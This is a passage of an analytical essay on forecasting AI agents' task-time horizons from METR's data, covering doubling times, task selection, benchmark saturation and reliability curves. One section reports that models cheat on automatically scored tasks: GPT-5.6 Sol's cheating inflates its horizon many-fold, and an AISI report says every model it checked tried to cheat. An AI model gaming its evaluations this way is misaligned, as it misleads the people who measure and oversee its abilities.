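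If the model's predictions failed, anyone could rescue it by moving the second inflection to a later date or adding a third sigmoid. That would be a serious fault in a forecast, but Ge and colleagues said they were not trying to make a rigorous one. They wanted to show how fragile the existing exponential forecasts were, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They also acknowledged that they had judged each curve on the same few AI models they used to fit it, and that their curves had more parameters than METR's.

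Their dates have held up badly, but their argument about fragility has held up much better. Data alone cannot rule out an S-curve with a ceiling well above the present horizon. If progress has come from a series of separate techniques, each of which levels off, extending METR's line assumes that new ones will keep arriving. Fitting more curves to the same horizons can't settle whether they will, because that depends on what causes the growth.

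### Why the curve might steepen

The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth does not depend on data. An agent that could do any task a person can, however long it takes, would succeed at least 50% of the time at every task length, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such an agent ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's 2025 paper, considers this a good argument.

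METR's Ajeya Cotra describes how it could happen in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Several people can't usefully share the job of finding one simple bug, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But people can divide a month-long software project into parts and work on them at the same time, and they almost always divide projects that take years. Cotra suggests that many large projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In that case, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size. Some would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and all would keep records so that none needed to remember the whole project.

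Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a long project benefit from understanding the wider picture, much of which never gets into the written plan. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. Still, agents cost little and can do much more planning and record-keeping than human teams would put up with, and she expects that the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

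If she is right, the horizon could rise sharply without a matching jump in ability, because beyond a certain length extra hours would add little difficulty. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task by how long a large team would need to finish it. A project that takes one person a year might take a team a few weeks, so a sharp upward bend in the ordinary horizon could look much milder when measured in team time.

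The infinite-horizon argument doesn't establish when the bend would come. It could come at a horizon of 20 hours or 20,000 hours, and seven years of exponential growth are compatible with either. A new kind of system might also appear suddenly, with no sign of a bend in the models before it. The argument also assumes that someone will build an agent with an infinite horizon, which a person who expects an S-curve may doubt.

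An agent that completed 55% of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% horizon, even though it would fail almost half the time.

### How one parameter moves the date by decades

Forecasters who use this argument have to choose how quickly the doublings get shorter. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, sets this in its forecasting model with a parameter called the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which plays much the same role as r in the formula above. A value below 1 makes growth faster than exponential, a value of 1 keeps it exponential, and a value above 1 makes it slower than exponential.

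In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method, Kwa pointed out that this parameter can move the arrival of the model's first automated coder, an AI system able to take over a company's programming, from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its true value. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the range is even wider, since the model also allows values above 1, which can push the date back indefinitely. Using their own settings for the other parameters, the member got 2035 with a value of exactly 1, but put little weight on that date because it also depends on how long a horizon an automated coder would need, which is also disputed.

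The simple formula shows why the parameter is so hard to measure. Suppose again that the first doubling takes four months:

| Value of r | Time for five doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 months | never |
| 0.99 | 19.6 months | 33 years |
| 0.95 | 18.1 months | 6.7 years |
| 0.9 | 16.4 months | 3.3 years |

METR's series has recorded about five doublings, a 32-fold increase, since early 2025. Telling r = 0.95 from r = 0.9 would require knowing how long those doublings took to within about two months. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of growth at this pace. Yet the horizon would become infinite more than three years later at r = 0.95 than at r = 0.9.

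Kwa still stands by the 2025 paper's long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months and its extrapolation to a one-month horizon in about 2030. He trusts the slope because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the trend. He is less confident about the speed-up in 2025 because it depends on long tasks, and the human times for most of those are estimates.

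A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports his view of the slope. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not check whether more skilled people had tended to do the harder tasks, a pattern that could change the doubling time.

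### How the fitting window changes the answer

The doubling time depends far more on which models are included than on any of these corrections. It was 207 days for models since 2019. METR (2026) found 131 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days for models since 2024. The longest of these is 2.3 times the shortest.

The task suite also affects the measured doubling time. On the old suite, it was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

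Part of the fast pace since 2024 may come from the uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian described, on which tasks barely get harder for AI systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. In mid-2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes, inside that range, so a modest gain in ability could greatly lengthen the next models' horizons. But this can't explain the whole speed-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already beyond the range in February 2025, with a horizon of an hour. If Astra's was 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon still doubled every 104 days between those two models.

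A single change of pace can produce shorter doubling times in later windows, so they do not by themselves show that growth is faster than exponential. If the horizon doubled every 212 days until the start of 2024 and every 100 days after that, windows that began later in the slow period would give shorter doubling times, even though growth was exponential before and after the change. If the doubling time had kept falling, it should by now be below 89 days, but press accounts of the November update put it at about 110. For public models, one change of pace around 2024 therefore fits the horizons at least as well as continuous steepening. METR's separate study of Anthropic, which included unreleased models and used a different index, did find a recent speed-up.

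Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. To reach a working month of 167 hours, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 207 days, that would take 23 months, until February 2028. At 131 days per doubling it would take 15 months, until around June 2027, and at 89 days it would take 10 months, until January 2027.

The starting point is also uncertain, so the next table repeats the calculation from both ends of METR's interval, 8.5 and 55 hours, and from the roughly 40 hours reported for Astra. Any official replacement for the Astra figure should appear on the page for METR's update, by Kinniment and colleagues.

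| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 207 days | At 131 days | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours, March 2026 | 4.3 | 29 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 3.4 | 23 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 55 hours, March 2026 | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 2.1 | 14 months | 9 months | 6 months |

The March starting points give dates from August 2026 to August 2028. The two earliest, in August and October 2026, have already passed, and according to press accounts the best public agents have a horizon of about a week. So either the true horizon in March was well below 55 hours or growth was slower than the rates used to calculate those two dates. Starting from Astra narrows the range to between March and November 2027. All of these dates assume exponential growth, so they could be too early if growth follows an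 S-curve, or too late if it is faster than exponential.

### What past forecasts got right and wrong

The long-run trend has turned out much too slow. At 212 days per doubling, o1's horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024 would have grown to about five hours by September 2026. Astra's reported horizon is 40 hours, which amounts to nearly six doublings instead of three. Kwa and colleagues' projection from the 2024–2025 models alone, which put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028, still looks reasonable. The smaller sample was noisier, but it did better because it left out the slower years.

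Cotra's forecasts were wrong in both directions. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. She gave a 20% chance each to less than 15 hours and more than 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

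By November, the reported figure was about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's January range and less than half her revised guess. METR's update covered only public models, and the year was not quite over, but Cotra seems to have read too much into one very noisy result. As Lee wrote in April, the interval for Opus 4.6 was too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

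Other forecasters had expected too much too soon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reviewed the case for very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he had found the arguments for a jump to an eight-hour horizon by that point reasonably compelling. GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, with a doubling time of about 135 days compared with 210 historically, but without any very large jumps. An agent passed eight hours about six months later. His forecast for 2026 was too low. According to thezvi, he expected AI to speed up its own development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

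AI 2027 is the best-known forecast with a faster-than-exponential curve. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion, compared the forecast with GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. One noted that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025 and called the gap strong evidence against it. Another pointed out that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a software repair test, by the end of August, when the best model had about 75%.

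The doubts about 2025 were justified. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, more than three doublings short of the curve. But Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, which means the curve was only a few months early. The gap then widened again. By Naam's account, the original chart showed agents completing tasks that take months by November 2026. The best public agents could complete tasks of about a week, and only at a 50% success rate, while the chart used 80%.

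However, thezvi notes that the speed-up in AI research METR measured at Anthropic came several months earlier than AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, agents first learn to handle very long coding tasks and then greatly speed up research. If the research speed-up is early while the horizons are late, forecasters can't simply infer the date of one from the other. Some forecasters have since brought their dates forward. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all".

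Compared with later measurements, Cotra's January median was less than one doubling too low, her March guess was about 1.3 doublings too high, and the eight-hour possibility Greenblatt had considered was 1.8 doublings too high. This is a small, informal sample of people who already followed the field closely, but it gives some support for projecting the recent pace about a year ahead, with a margin of a doubling or two (currently four to seven months) either way.

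The same record is very weak evidence about whether growth will continue for another ten doublings. Suppose the horizon is following an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours. When agents reach 40 hours, the original exponential would be at 42, and no existing test could detect the difference. Even if the ceiling were one working month, the exponential would be at 53 hours when agents reached 40, a gap well within the error of METR's recent measurements. A forecaster who had extended the exponential would have been very accurate up to that point, although agents would never get past a month.

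## How the choice of tasks shapes the trend

A time horizon describes how well an agent performs on one population of tasks, and a task suite is a sample from that population. A different mix of tasks can produce a different time horizon for the same agent and a different doubling time for the same series of agents.

Suppose half the tasks in a suite are programming tasks, on which an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours, and the other half are office tasks, on which its horizon is 30 minutes. If success falls equally steeply with task length in both halves, the agent's horizon on the whole suite is two hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If programming makes up three-quarters of the suite and the slope b is 0.6, the same agent's horizon is about four and a half hours.

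Growth rates combine in a similar way. If the programming horizon doubles every four months and the office horizon every twelve, the combined horizon of a suite with equal shares of each doubles every six months. If three-quarters of the tasks are programming, the combined horizon doubles every 4.4 months at first, and the doubling time later approaches four months, because an agent that fails every office task can still pass half the suite by passing two-thirds of the programming tasks. Someone who saw only the combined trend could not tell that agents were improving a third as fast on the office tasks, which make up a quarter of the suite.

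### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences between their 2025 tasks and real ones, a list Witkin quotes in his critique. Automatic scoring limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much they can depend on value judgments. No task involves other agents, and few require the agent to conserve a limited resource. Few carry a penalty for a single mistake, partly because harsher tasks would have made human completion times more expensive to collect. The environment usually changes only when the agent changes it.

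*The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, praises the quality of METR's problems and describes one of the harder ones. The agent has to write software that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any of them twice. The recorded human time is 23 hours and 37 minutes, and the specification is 3,000 words long. In a company, somebody would first have to work out the specification by asking colleagues who might disagree. Payments would keep arriving during the work, and a mistake could charge customers twice. Lee adds that the goals of a real project often change, and that people may not agree afterwards on whether the result is good.

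Agents can also exploit the programs that score tasks automatically. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* lists the three horizons that METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the high rate of cheating: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if the cheating runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The highest is 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat.

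Most of these differences make METR's tasks easier for an agent than ordinary work of the same length, which raises the measured horizon. Witkin points out that none of the models in the 2025 study passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. That would have lowered the line on the chart a great deal but changed its slope much less, since agents improved at a similar rate on the messier tasks.

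The slope may nevertheless depend on the kind of task. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, observes that people can write automatic tests only for problems whose solutions they can specify exactly in advance. A company can use the same specification to train a model, rewarding it whenever it meets the criteria. Agents should therefore improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to test. Naam likewise thinks that mechanical scoring has biased benchmarks towards clearly defined tasks. Consistent with this account, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, found that reasoning models had made striking progress in areas where answers are easy to verify, such as mathematics.

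If the essay is right, the similar slopes for messy and tidy tasks are not very reassuring. A program scored all those tasks, so companies could in principle have trained on any of them. Most of the models in that comparison also came out before companies began to rely so heavily on reinforcement learning.

Companies may also have trained on problems very close to METR's. According to *How to game the METR plot*, most of the published HCAST tasks lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had said it was targeting these abilities in its Codex coding models. Companies want models that are good at such work anyway, so progress on it might not carry over to work they care about less.

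Witkin also suggests that models may have seen the answers. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 study to HCAST's published contamination ratings. Eleven of those 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. This seems to conflict with Marcus and Davis's understanding that most of the problems were unpublished. Whatever the correct share, memorised answers raise a model's horizon, but they shorten the doubling time only if newer models have memorised more than older ones. Fitting separate trends to the families with and without public solutions would show whether that happened.

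### Whether human time measures difficulty

Marcus and Davis consider the scale itself a bigger problem than unrealistic tasks. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, but the time needed to answer a question depends on the reasoning involved, the person's knowledge of the subject, the available tools and much else. They think one could assemble a reasonable set of such tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another that take 20 minutes on average, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. They consider its official horizon of four minutes arbitrary and conclude that nobody can use the chart to make predictions.

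If Marcus and Davis's example is correct, the height of the trend line is very uncertain. Twenty minutes is 40 times 30 seconds, or 5.3 doublings, which would move any projected date by 21 months at a four-month doubling time and by 37 months at a seven-month one. But the slope would stay the same if the gap between the two sets of tasks were about 40-fold for every model, so the conclusion that no prediction is possible goes too far. The objection does show that a time horizon isn't a list of what an agent can do. As Marcus and Davis say, nobody would claim that GPT-3 could do anything a person can do in 15 seconds.

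*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether time horizons measure any single ability. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to say that Amundsen's task was three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard because they need a lot of calculation, a new scientific idea, or another person's trust. The essay also argues that a good measure of agency in AI systems should help describe differences between people, but that no one would explain Isaac Newton's productivity by the length of his time horizon.

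A commenter replied that this check may be too strict, because AI systems and people can have different limits. Working memory explains much of the variation in human intelligence, but it might explain almost none among beings that all had vastly more of it than we do. Another commenter defended the trend as an empirical regularity that doesn't need a theory to explain it. Researchers rely on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls steadily as the model gets larger and trains on more data. No first principle explains why lower error should bring so many useful abilities.

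The empirical defence depends on how well the time a task takes people predicts whether agents succeed at it. Readers of *How to game the METR plot* checked this with METR's published data. Across the whole 2025 suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in how often models passed a task. Without the single-step tasks, which take people less than half a minute, it accounted for 51%. A co-author of METR's study replied that any narrower range of lengths will lower this percentage, because it leaves less variation for length to explain. That is correct, but the longer tasks are the ones that matter for today's agents, and about half of the variation among them comes from something other than length. Human time is therefore a poor guide to the result on a single task, although it predicts the average over many tasks fairly well.

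The early result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how a model can seem to fail tasks because they are long when the cause is something else. The model passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four, and the fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. But the longer group contained only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Anthropic may have been wary of training its models for hacking. If so, the model's horizon was short partly because most of the six tasks tested hacking.

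The post also asked whether METR's method produces exponential growth almost automatically. It used only each model's average score on the suite, not which tasks the model had passed, and assumed a fixed slope for the curve, yet still recovered a straight line on the logarithmic chart. A METR researcher, replying in a personal capacity, fitted a quite different curve to the results and still found exponential growth, though with much larger error bars. Another reader assumed no curve and estimated each model's success at a given task length from tasks of similar length, which also widened the intervals but left the trend much the same. The post's author then accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter.

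The researcher's own explanation was that METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of how long they take humans, and that models' raw scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. OpenAI's o3 scored about 66%, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. In seven months, the scores rose by about nine points, while the time horizon METR calculated from the same runs roughly tripled.

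The horizon grows exponentially because models' success rates fall by a similar amount each time the human time for a task doubles, not because of how METR spaced its tasks. Adding fifty ten-minute tasks would raise every recent model's average score but would barely change the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Tripling the horizon may matter more than a nine-point rise in average score suggests, but that depends on what people can do with the longer tasks, which neither chart measures.

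METR has since tried a scale based on money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The metric doesn't use pass-or-fail scoring, and it counts the cost of computing as well as labour.

METR estimated AI models' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates that a further 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version, at up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 made the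 program about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

The new scale still depends on human time, which is hard to measure. It calculates the human cost from an estimate of hours that METR calls very uncertain. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. Counting only the time spent on successful improvements would give a far lower human cost, and therefore a far lower horizon for the agents.

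### Whether the trend is the same in other fields

Marcus and Davis also warned that software might be unlike other fields. They noted that METR's paper included this caution but that social media posts about the paper left it out. Later in 2025, METR published estimates of horizons in other fields. According to commenters on *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, horizons seemed to grow exponentially in many fields, often doubling in less than ten months, but the rate varied from one field to another. One commenter took this as slight evidence that the approach works across fields, but as no evidence that a horizon measured in one field applies in another.

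AISI's cybersecurity tasks provide a more recent comparison. The institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded both trends. The lower estimate is close to the pace on METR's suite, which is some evidence that METR's trend is not peculiar to its own tasks. The evidence is limited because cybersecurity and software have a lot in common. As with software, a program can check whether an attack on a test system worked, and a company can train on the result.

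A forecast depends heavily on whether fields differ in level or in rate. If a field's horizon is a sixteenth of the one in software, it is four doublings behind. If both double every four months, the field will stay 16 months behind, and the software chart can be used to forecast it. If the other field doubles only every eight months, it will take 32 months to reach software's current level. By then software will have doubled eight more times, widening the gap from four doublings to eight.

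The evidence suggests that fields differ in both respects, though the differences in level are easier to establish. Levels differ even within AI research at one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone had a success rate of 79% for monitoring the training of a model, 35% for launching such training and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Marcus gives an example far outside software in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026). He says we cannot assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon could watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discuss its main plot points sensibly. He also notes that Claude Mythos Preview, which stood out on METR's chart, was not far off the existing trend on Epoch AI's broader capabilities index.

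A difference in rate takes longer to detect because it requires several measurements of each field over time, which few fields outside software have.

### Tasks that call for judgment

Judgment tasks, such as choosing a research direction, are tasks whose results nobody can check quickly and automatically. In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues went beyond automatically scored work and included judgment tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

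Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level on these tasks that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A reader who saw only one of these findings would conclude either that agents had made no progress or that they had just become good enough. Both findings can be true if the bar is a competent design rather than one METR would actually use, but Newsroom America's account does not define it.

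Two grades a year apart show improvement, but they don't give a doubling time, because the distance from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit. They also don't show how far a borderline design is from a useful one. It would also help to know what share of human-designed evaluations would satisfy the same graders. Experienced researchers discard many of their own ideas, so if METR's staff would find one human design in ten useful, a run of failures by agents would mean less than if they would find half useful.

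On the philosophical arguments, which had a human comparison, the models did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a similar task when it tested Claude Opus 5.5, before the model's release in September, to see whether it would greatly accelerate research at Anthropic. The task, one of five, came from a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Judging arguments is relevant to AI research because much of a researcher's work consists of deciding whether an argument holds before anyone has run an experiment. Ratings make this skill testable, but they treat the raters' opinion as the right answer, so a model that judged arguments better than the raters would lose points for disagreeing with them.

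A separate experiment found that the result depends on which part of research one tests. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Their success at study design seems to contradict METR's finding about evaluation design. But designing a study for a given question may be easier, since social scientists broadly agree on what makes a design sound, whereas someone designing an evaluation also has to decide what is worth measuring. If so, both experiments found agents weakest at choosing what to work on.

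Hall and Myers also cite a much more optimistic analysis of "experimental research taste", according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Calculating a doubling time requires a numerical score, and any test that scores taste makes part of that judgment checkable. Companies can train AI on that part. Agents could remain worse than people at the rest, such as judging whether a question will still seem worth asking in five years, and such a trend would not show it.

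Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the weaknesses of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. The results so far support the claim that agents are worse at these judgment tasks than at coding. But there are too few results to tell whether agents are also improving more slowly at them, which forecasters would need to know to predict when research could be automated.

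### Scores that run out, and tests that replace them

Most tests other than METR's report a percentage of correct answers, which cannot go below 0 or above 100. Near either end, even steady progress looks slow. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. The best score then was about 5%. By September 2026 it was 97.6%, on a corrected version of the set. Suppose a model's odds of success, the number of problems it solves divided by the number it fails, had grown by the same factor every month in between. The scores would have been as follows:

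| Months since launch | Score | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 3.5 | 22% | 17 points |
| 7 | 59% | 38 points |
| 10.5 | 88% | 29 points |
| 14 | 97.6% | 9 points |
| 17.5 | 99.5% | 2 points |

The odds grow by a factor of about 5.3 in every row, but someone who looked only at the scores would think progress sped up in the first half and stalled in the second. An S-shaped curve of test scores is therefore not evidence that progress sped up in the steep middle part or that ability is now levelling off.

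Which test shows the fastest progress can depend on how progress is measured. Bengio and colleagues reported that during 2025, scores rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from over 100 fields; from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath; and from 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in the natural sciences. Humanity's Last Exam had the largest gain both in percentage points and in the odds of a correct answer, which rose more than sixfold, compared with less than twofold on GPQA Diamond. But the error rate fell by 40% on GPQA Diamond and only 21% on Humanity's Last Exam. Which measure matters depends on the use. A company that wants an assistant it can trust will care about the errors, and a mathematician with an unsolved problem will care whether the model can solve it at all.

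Once the best systems reach a test's ceiling, which may be below 100%, the test no longer separates them and researchers replace it. Notes from the Circus recounts how OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the industry's standard test of software repair, in February 2026. OpenAI's audit had found material faults in 59.4% of the problems it examined, and every leading model it tested could reproduce, for some tasks, the original human repair or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation on 8 July because about 30% of the new test's tasks were also broken. By then, the best score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task had rejected correct answers, no model could have scored much above 70% through programming skill alone, so either many of the faults made tasks easier to pass or some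 of the gain did not come from better programming.

Replacing saturated tests also affects which abilities people hear about. Imagine two kinds of work that matter equally. Agents' horizons double every four months in one and every twelve months in the other, and each test covers five doublings before it saturates. Agents will then saturate a test every 20 months in the faster kind and every 60 months in the slower. After five years, researchers will have retired three tests of the faster kind and one of the slower, so three-quarters of the news about beaten benchmarks will have been about the faster kind, even though it is only half of the work.

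The choice of new tests can also make progress look faster than it is. Researchers learn little from a test on which every model scores zero, so they tend to build tests that the next few models can partly pass. Scores on such a test start near the bottom of the steep part of the curve, so they will rise rapidly soon after publication even if the underlying progress is ordinary. The record also omits abilities for which nobody can write a good test.

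The choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole trend. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, granted that it had become hard to create a benchmark that lasts, but he did not think AI's repeated success on tests was purely an artefact of measurement, because practical uses of AI had also grown quickly. He noted that until about ten years earlier, people could easily name things that almost any human could do and AI systems could not, such as recognising an object in a picture or transcribing speech. AI systems can now do these tasks, although people had not picked them for being nearly within AI's reach.

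## Reliability, and the gap between tests and real work

An agent fails half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, and how much this matters depends mostly on how hard the failures are to find.

### When success half the time is enough

Suppose a programmer wants a function to run faster and already has tests that check whether its output is still correct. She can start an agent, run the tests on whatever it submits, and start again if they fail. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, she needs two attempts on average, and five give her a 97% chance of at least one that works. The real gain is smaller, because an agent that misunderstands a task once tends to misunderstand it again, but each failure wastes only some computing time. Programmers call this kind of automatic check a test oracle. According to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the most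 important question about a month-long task is whether it has a test oracle. The reviewer is sure that if it does, some model will succeed at the task half the time within five years.

Without an automatic way to verify the agent's result, a person has to check it. If the task would take that person H hours, checking takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p, then delegating the task and redoing it by hand after a failure takes the person c + (1 − p)H hours on average. Delegating therefore saves time only if c is less than pH. At a 50% success rate, checking must take less than half as long as doing the work.

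The check also has to catch the errors. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good result and spots nine out of ten bad ones. The share of accepted results that are wrong then falls from one in eleven when the agent succeeds half the time to about one in a thousand when it succeeds 99% of the time.

Open-ended research can't be checked quickly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Reviewing them required experts who had spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues needed over a hundred more hours with the agents' logs to understand the failures. The agents could also have AI tools review their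 drafts, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the experts later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, so the AI reviews did little good. Two papers are a very small sample, and the expert reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

Marcus made reliability his main complaint about METR's chart in May 2026. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph by solving nearly every task in the suite. Marcus answered that this was true only at the 50% success level, and that the same tasks left plenty of headroom at 80% and more at 95%. He is right about the headroom, but the suite can't measure a 95% horizon well, because a few ambiguous or faulty tasks are enough to keep any agent below that rate.

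People also failed about half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks. Epoch AI considered whether this excuses the agents' failures and mostly rejected the idea. Many of the people lacked the right expertise, or gave up because they were bored or interrupted, and the way METR paid them encouraged some to guess quickly or quit early. An employee who knows the job and has to finish it would probably fail much less often.

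### How quickly success falls with length

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple model of how an agent's success depends on the length of a task. He assumed a constant hazard, meaning that every minute of human time in a task carries the same risk of a mistake that ruins the attempt. The success rate is then

success = 2^(−t/T50)

where t is the human time and T50 is the agent's 50% horizon. The same formula describes radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Success would fall in this way if a task were a chain of steps and the agent had to get every one right. With ten steps and a 93.3% chance at each, it completes the whole chain half the time.

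Solving the formula for t gives a horizon of T50 × log₂(1/p) at any success rate p. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. The 99% horizon would take another 6.1 doublings to reach 16 hours, or about two years if the horizon doubles every four months.

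The measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are lower than 0.32. The ratio was about 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Mythos Preview it was at most 0.19, or 0.25 using Naam's rounder figure of four hours for the 80% horizon.

Variation between tasks can produce this gap even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half. It completes 88% of the easier three-hour tasks and 12.5% of the harder ones, so its 50% horizon on the whole set is three hours. Its 80% horizon is only 40 minutes, or 0.22 times the 50% horizon, because it fails many of the harder tasks even when they are short. If the half-lives differ by a factor of 100 instead of 16, the ratio falls to about 0.15.

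In such a mixture, the measured risk per minute falls as tasks get longer, because most of the long tasks the agent completes are the easier kind. Gus Hamilton found this pattern in METR's data. He used a Weibull curve, which replaces t/T50 in Ord's formula with (t/T50)^K. If K = 1, the risk per minute is constant, and if K is lower, the risk falls over time. K was clearly below 1 for every agent and mostly about 0.6. Ord accepted the correction. Part of the fall could also happen within individual tasks, if agents make most of their fatal mistakes early, for example by misreading the instructions.

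For the people METR timed, K was about 0.4. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on short ones. This may be because people are better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. But the human data combine workers of different skill, which would lower K even if nobody repaired any mistakes.

The next table applies Ord's curve, METR's logistic curve and Hamilton's to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

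| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, b = 0.6 | Weibull, K = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 32 minutes | 13 minutes |
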